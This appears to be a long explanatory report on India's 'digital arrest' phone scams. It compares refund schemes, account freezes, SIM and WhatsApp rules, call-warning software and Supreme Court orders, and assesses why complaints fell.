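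Since 2015, anyone in South Korea who receives a transfer of a million won (roughly $700) or more has had to wait 30 minutes before taking it out of a cash machine. Gangs adapted by having victims withdraw the cash themselves and hand it to a courier. These handovers rose from less than a tenth of voice-phishing cases in 2019 to nearly three-quarters in 2021. The delay did not end the fraud, but it may still have helped, since police can arrest a courier.

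Freezing accounts harms some innocent people too, such as a shopkeeper whose customer paid with stolen money. In December 2025 the Supreme Court of India let police freeze accounts that appeared to hold the proceeds of cybercrime, even before registering a case. Two High Courts had given conflicting rulings on freezes, and the Supreme Court asked the government to appeal both. People whose accounts are frozen can now complain through an online system that covers 123,590 branches of 69 banks.

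### Making banks pay

A bank that has to refund victims has a financial reason to invest in stopping fraud. The UK, Singapore and India have approached this differently.

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | India, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 7 October 2024 | 16 December 2024 | RBI's target is 31 December 2026 |
| When victims get money back | Usually, unless they were grossly negligent | When a bank or phone company failed in a listed duty | When the bank's lack of due diligence led to the fraud |
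| Limit | £85,000 per claim | Loss covered by the scheme | At least the amount lost |
| Payment to a false policeman | Covered, if sent by domestic bank transfer | Not covered if the victim made the payment | Covered, if someone establishes the bank's failure |

In Britain, the sending and receiving banks normally split the refund equally, so the bank that opened the mule account also pays. In the scheme's first nine months, victims recovered about 88% of the money it covered. But reported losses to scams in which customers made the payment themselves were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because of investment scams. Refunds have clearly moved losses from victims to banks, but it is less clear that they have reduced theft.

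The objection that refunds would make customers careless seems weak in the case of digital arrest, since few people would risk days of terror because a bank might repay them. False claims and delays for honest customers are more serious problems. The British limit of £85,000 would also leave some digital-arrest victims with most of their loss, as Malhotra lost more than twenty times that amount.

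India plans to base compensation on fault. Daily Pioneer's *SC asks WhatsApp, others to list measures to prevent digital arrest* reports that the Supreme Court, in an order from its 29 October hearing, said the RBI's rules must make institutions compensate victims in full where a failure of due diligence caused the fraud. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that without penalties the banks "will never mend their ways", Roy reported. Justice Bagchi asked why banks should not face strict liability, which would make them pay without proof of fault.

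A fault rule rewards good precautions, since a careful bank doesn't pay. But the victim may have to wait for an investigation to find out what the bank did wrong, and most of the evidence is in the bank's records. The Court also wants banks to suspend unusual payments, notify the nearest police station automatically and have someone verify the payments in person. Police could manage this for a small number of very large transfers. But at the 1% error rate in the example above, one bank would report 10,000 honest customers to them every month.

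### Phone networks, SIM cards and WhatsApp

Since October 2024, India's phone companies have checked calls from abroad that display Indian mobile numbers. The system blocks the call if the subscriber isn't actually roaming overseas. The government reported that it blocked 1.35 crore (13.5 million) calls in the first 24 hours. Calls from genuine travellers should pass the check.

People reported digital-arrest scams almost as often in early 2025 as in 2024, so blocking spoofed calls had made little difference to these reports by then. Gangs can call over WhatsApp instead, or use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and turn internet calls from abroad into local ones.

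In December the Supreme Court criticised phone companies' "alarming, negligent, and irresponsible attitude" to issuing SIM cards, especially when they issue several to one person. In February it gave the government three weeks to issue rules on identifying subscribers and possessing SIM boxes. By August the SIM-box rules were in force, but the identification rules were still awaiting final approval.

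Stricter identity checks make SIM cards harder to buy for everyone, including migrants without a settled address. Even perfect checks wouldn't stop gangs from paying people to register cards in their own names, as they do with bank accounts. In November 2025 the telecoms department told messaging services to stop working on phones that don't contain the SIM card used to register the account. This would make it harder to run an Indian WhatsApp account from Cambodia after somebody has supplied the registration code, but it would also inconvenience people who travel with a foreign SIM card or use a second device.

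Kapil Sibal, representing WhatsApp, told the Supreme Court in October that the company had acted against 9,400 accounts and was developing software to identify suspicious ones and warn users. That is far fewer than the 83,668 WhatsApp accounts that the Home Ministry said the authorities had identified and blocked by early 2025, though the two figures may cover different periods and kinds of account. WhatsApp can't listen to encrypted calls, but it can see whether an account is new, calls many strangers or has been reported.

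### Warning the victim during the call

Software on the victim's phone could monitor calls for the pattern of a scam and warn the victim while it is happening. ScriptMind, a Korean project published in 2026, trained a fairly small language model on 571 real phone-scam cases to recognise the steps of a scam and predict what the caller would say next. The model did 13% better than GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. In simulated scam calls, its warnings raised participants' suspicion and kept it higher.

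Suspicion alone did not protect Shweta Arya, and the ScriptMind participants faced no real threat or loss. A warning that predicts the caller's next demand might be more effective, because the victim can then see the prediction come true.

False alarms are a bigger problem for calls than for bank payments, because there are so many calls. Suppose each person receives 1,000 calls a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, or ten per person. If one person in 4,400 becomes a victim each year, the software will raise 44,000 false alarms for every victim, and people will learn to ignore it. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the number to 440.

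Google offers scam detection on some Pixel phones, but users have to turn it on. It analyses ordinary phone calls on the device, so the audio doesn't have to leave the phone. Many digital arrests, however, take place on WhatsApp, where a phone's maker may not have access to the call.

In August the Supreme Court asked two ministries and I4C to examine a "kill switch" that would interrupt audio and video calls after a set time. It asked whether the switch would be feasible and effective, and what safeguards and alternatives existed. Constant watching is central to the fraud, so interrupting the call could give a victim time to think or ring a relative.

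If a time limit cut off the call, the caller could ring back, and a victim who believes he is under arrest would probably answer. The caller could also tell him in advance to expect the interruption. The limit would also cut off families who leave a video call running, people at remote medical appointments and lawyers at online court hearings. A less intrusive version would pause long calls from unknown accounts and show a message saying that no officer arrests anyone by video. Nobody appears to have tested either version on people under pressure.

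### The Supreme Court case

The case that began with the Ambala couple's letter has become India's main forum for deciding who should stop digital arrest.

| Hearing | What the Court did |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | Asked the central government, the CBI and the state of Haryana to respond |
| 1 December 2025 | Made the CBI the main investigator and told states to let it work in their territory |
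| 9 February 2026 | Ordered a common procedure for returning money and asked officials to work out compensation |
| 4 August 2026 | Set a deadline for debit-hold rules and asked for studies of shared liability and the kill switch |
| 29 October 2026 | Said negligent institutions must repay victims and asked WhatsApp and similar services for their plans |
| 30 November 2026 | Gave banks 48 hours to release frozen money after a refund order |

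The CBI normally needs a state's consent to investigate there, so the December order removed an obstacle to pursuing gangs with victims in different states. But the CBI then decided to take only cases with losses of at least ₹10 crore. The Ambala couple lost about a tenth of that. A committee of officials has since asked the CBI to consider lowering the threshold and adding together losses caused by the same network. Adding them together matters more, because a gang can steal ₹80 crore without taking ₹10 crore from any one victim.

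The CBI has few cases, though the exact number is somewhat unclear. In July the Attorney General spoke of around 20 major digital fraud cases, according to Daily Pioneer's *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law* (2026). A status report dated 3 August listed ten digital-arrest cases and several connected ones. The Attorney General's figure probably includes the connected cases or other kinds of fraud.

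At the July hearing the Chief Justice suggested making digital arrest a separate offence with heavier penalties. The Attorney General replied that the law already covered it, while the Solicitor General said a draft bill might deal with both digital arrest and deepfakes. A new offence might simplify prosecutions, but the Kalyani court was able to impose life sentences under existing law, and police have had more trouble finding the callers than finding a law to charge them under.

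The RBI had proposed to issue its new rules by 30 November and put them into effect by 31 December. At the 30 November hearing, the latest so far, the Court was still asking the RBI to consider adding "velocity checks" to detect money moving unusually fast (Mohanty, 2026, *Digital arrest scams*). The government's sixth status report, filed for that hearing, recorded further falls in complaints and losses and described a compensation scheme under consideration.

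### Money returned to victims

By August 2026, officials had returned about ₹18.05 crore (roughly $2 million) to victims in 36,290 cases, according to the government's report to the Court. That averages about ₹5,000 ($55) a case, less than 2% of the average reported loss to digital arrest. The report does not limit these cases to digital arrest, and many were probably small frauds of other kinds. S. P. Oswal's ₹5.25 crore would make up 29% of the total.

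Banks have blocked far more money than that. In December 2025 the Home Ministry said its fraud-reporting system had "saved" more than ₹7,000 crore across all cyber fraud since 2021. "Saved" here means stopped before criminals could take it out, and much of the money may have remained frozen. The ₹18.05 crore is about a quarter of one per cent of that total. The true share returned must be higher, because the restoration system is new and courts can also return money outside it.

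The 48-hour rule addresses the last delay, between an authority ordering a refund and the bank paying it. Mohanty reported that some victims had waited weeks or months for that payment. The rule doesn't speed up the earlier steps, in which police trace the money and an authority decides whose it is. That decision can be difficult when several victims have paid into one mule account and only part of the money remains.

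Early reporting matters more than any of these rules, because a gang can empty an account within minutes. Nineteen states now run e-Zero FIR, a system that turns some online complaints into registered police cases wherever the crime took place. It would have spared Arya some of the 20 days she spent trying to register her case. It can't help victims who spend weeks believing they are cooperating with the police.

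### Raids and prosecutions

The best test of whether raids work is the police action against an earlier fraud, in which call-centre workers near Mumbai rang Americans and posed as the US tax office. In October 2016 police raided the call centres, at Mira Road, questioned more than 700 people and arrested about 70. US prosecutors then charged dozens of people in both countries, and American courts later jailed more than 20.

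Reports of the tax scam to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, fell by about 95% soon afterwards. Reporting is voluntary, but such a large, sudden drop suggests that a few call centres had made most of the calls.

Callers then turned to impersonating the Social Security Administration. The FTC received about 3,200 reports of this in 2017 and more than 35,000 in 2018, and reported losses rose from $210,000 to $10 million. In the year to March 2019 they reached $19 million, more than the $17 million the tax scam took in its peak year, 2016. No one has shown that the same people made both sets of calls, but the raids gave Americans perhaps a year or two of relief from callers posing as officials.

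The raids on Southeast Asia's scam compounds have been much larger. Myanmar handed about 41,000 fraud suspects to China in 2023. In February 2025, armed groups on Myanmar's border with Thailand released around 7,000 people from compounds after Thailand cut off electricity to the area. The US charged Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, in October 2025 and seized bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

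These operations freed many trafficked workers, which alone justifies them. Their effect on fraud is less clear. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported that the gangs were spreading to Africa, South America and the Pacific. Reported losses to government impersonators rose in the US that year, and official-impersonation cases in Singapore more than doubled.

Raids on call centres also leave the mule accounts in place, and gangs can replace the callers they lose. Access to accounts may limit how much a gang can steal, so arresting account suppliers and corrupt bank staff may be more effective than raids. The CBI's cases in India have mostly followed the accounts, but because accounts are easier to trace.

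### Why Indian complaints fell

Since 2024, complaints of digital arrest have fallen much faster than losses, and most of the drop came after February 2025. The proposed explanations predict somewhat different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns | Digital arrest falls, while frauds that the warnings don't mention hold up | Other cyber frauds grew in 2025, but complaints kept falling after the government cut back its recorded message |
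| Blocking SIM cards and accounts | Most frauds that use them fall together | Total cyber-fraud complaints rose 24% in 2025 |
| Raids abroad | Cases fall suddenly in several countries | The Indian fall followed the February 2025 releases closely, but American and Singaporean cases rose |
| Reclassification | Complaints fall much faster than losses | Complaints fell by about three-quarters and losses by half |
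| Fewer, richer victims | Complaints fall, the average loss rises and total losses hold up | The average loss rose, but total losses halved |

Reclassification, in which officials move minor cases such as ordinary blackmail into other categories, could explain most of the drop in complaints but probably not most of the drop in losses. At the current rate, 2026 will end with about 91,000 fewer complaints than 2024 and ₹966 crore less in losses. If officials had moved 91,000 cases, the average loss per case would have to exceed ₹1 lakh to explain the fall in losses. The average loss in 2022, when the category probably included many minor cases, was only ₹23,000. At that average, the moved cases would account for about ₹210 crore, or roughly a fifth of the fall.

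Gangs may well have chosen richer victims, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because they would then have earned about as much from fewer people. The average loss could also have risen because fewer people complained about failed calls. Publishing the number of victims by size of loss would distinguish the two possibilities.

Blocking WhatsApp accounts may explain better than blocking SIM cards why digital arrest fell while other telephone frauds did not. Every kind of telephone fraud uses SIM cards, so blocking them should have reduced the others too. The Home Ministry said the WhatsApp accounts it listed had been used specifically for digital arrest, so losing them would have hurt that fraud most. Gangs could have moved their remaining accounts and callers to investment scams.

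Campaigns would also have pushed gangs away from digital arrests and toward scams such as false share tips, because repeated warnings about fake police make people harder to deceive only with the first kind of scam. The trials found that the effect of warnings usually fades within weeks, so a lasting effect would depend on repetition, which news coverage of the Supreme Court case may have supplied. But the campaigns overlapped with account blocking, so their effects can't be separated in the national figures.

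The most likely explanation is some combination of campaigns and targeted blocking, with help from reclassification. Raids may have contributed to the sudden drop in early 2025 if the compounds that lost workers were the ones calling India, which nobody has established.

The decline also seems to have slowed. At its 29 October hearing, the Supreme Court put the year's losses so far at ₹800 crore, or about ₹81 crore a month, the same rate as in the January-to-August total reported by Hindustan Times. If gangs mostly moved to other frauds, the fall in digital-arrest losses greatly overstates the benefit to Indians as a whole.
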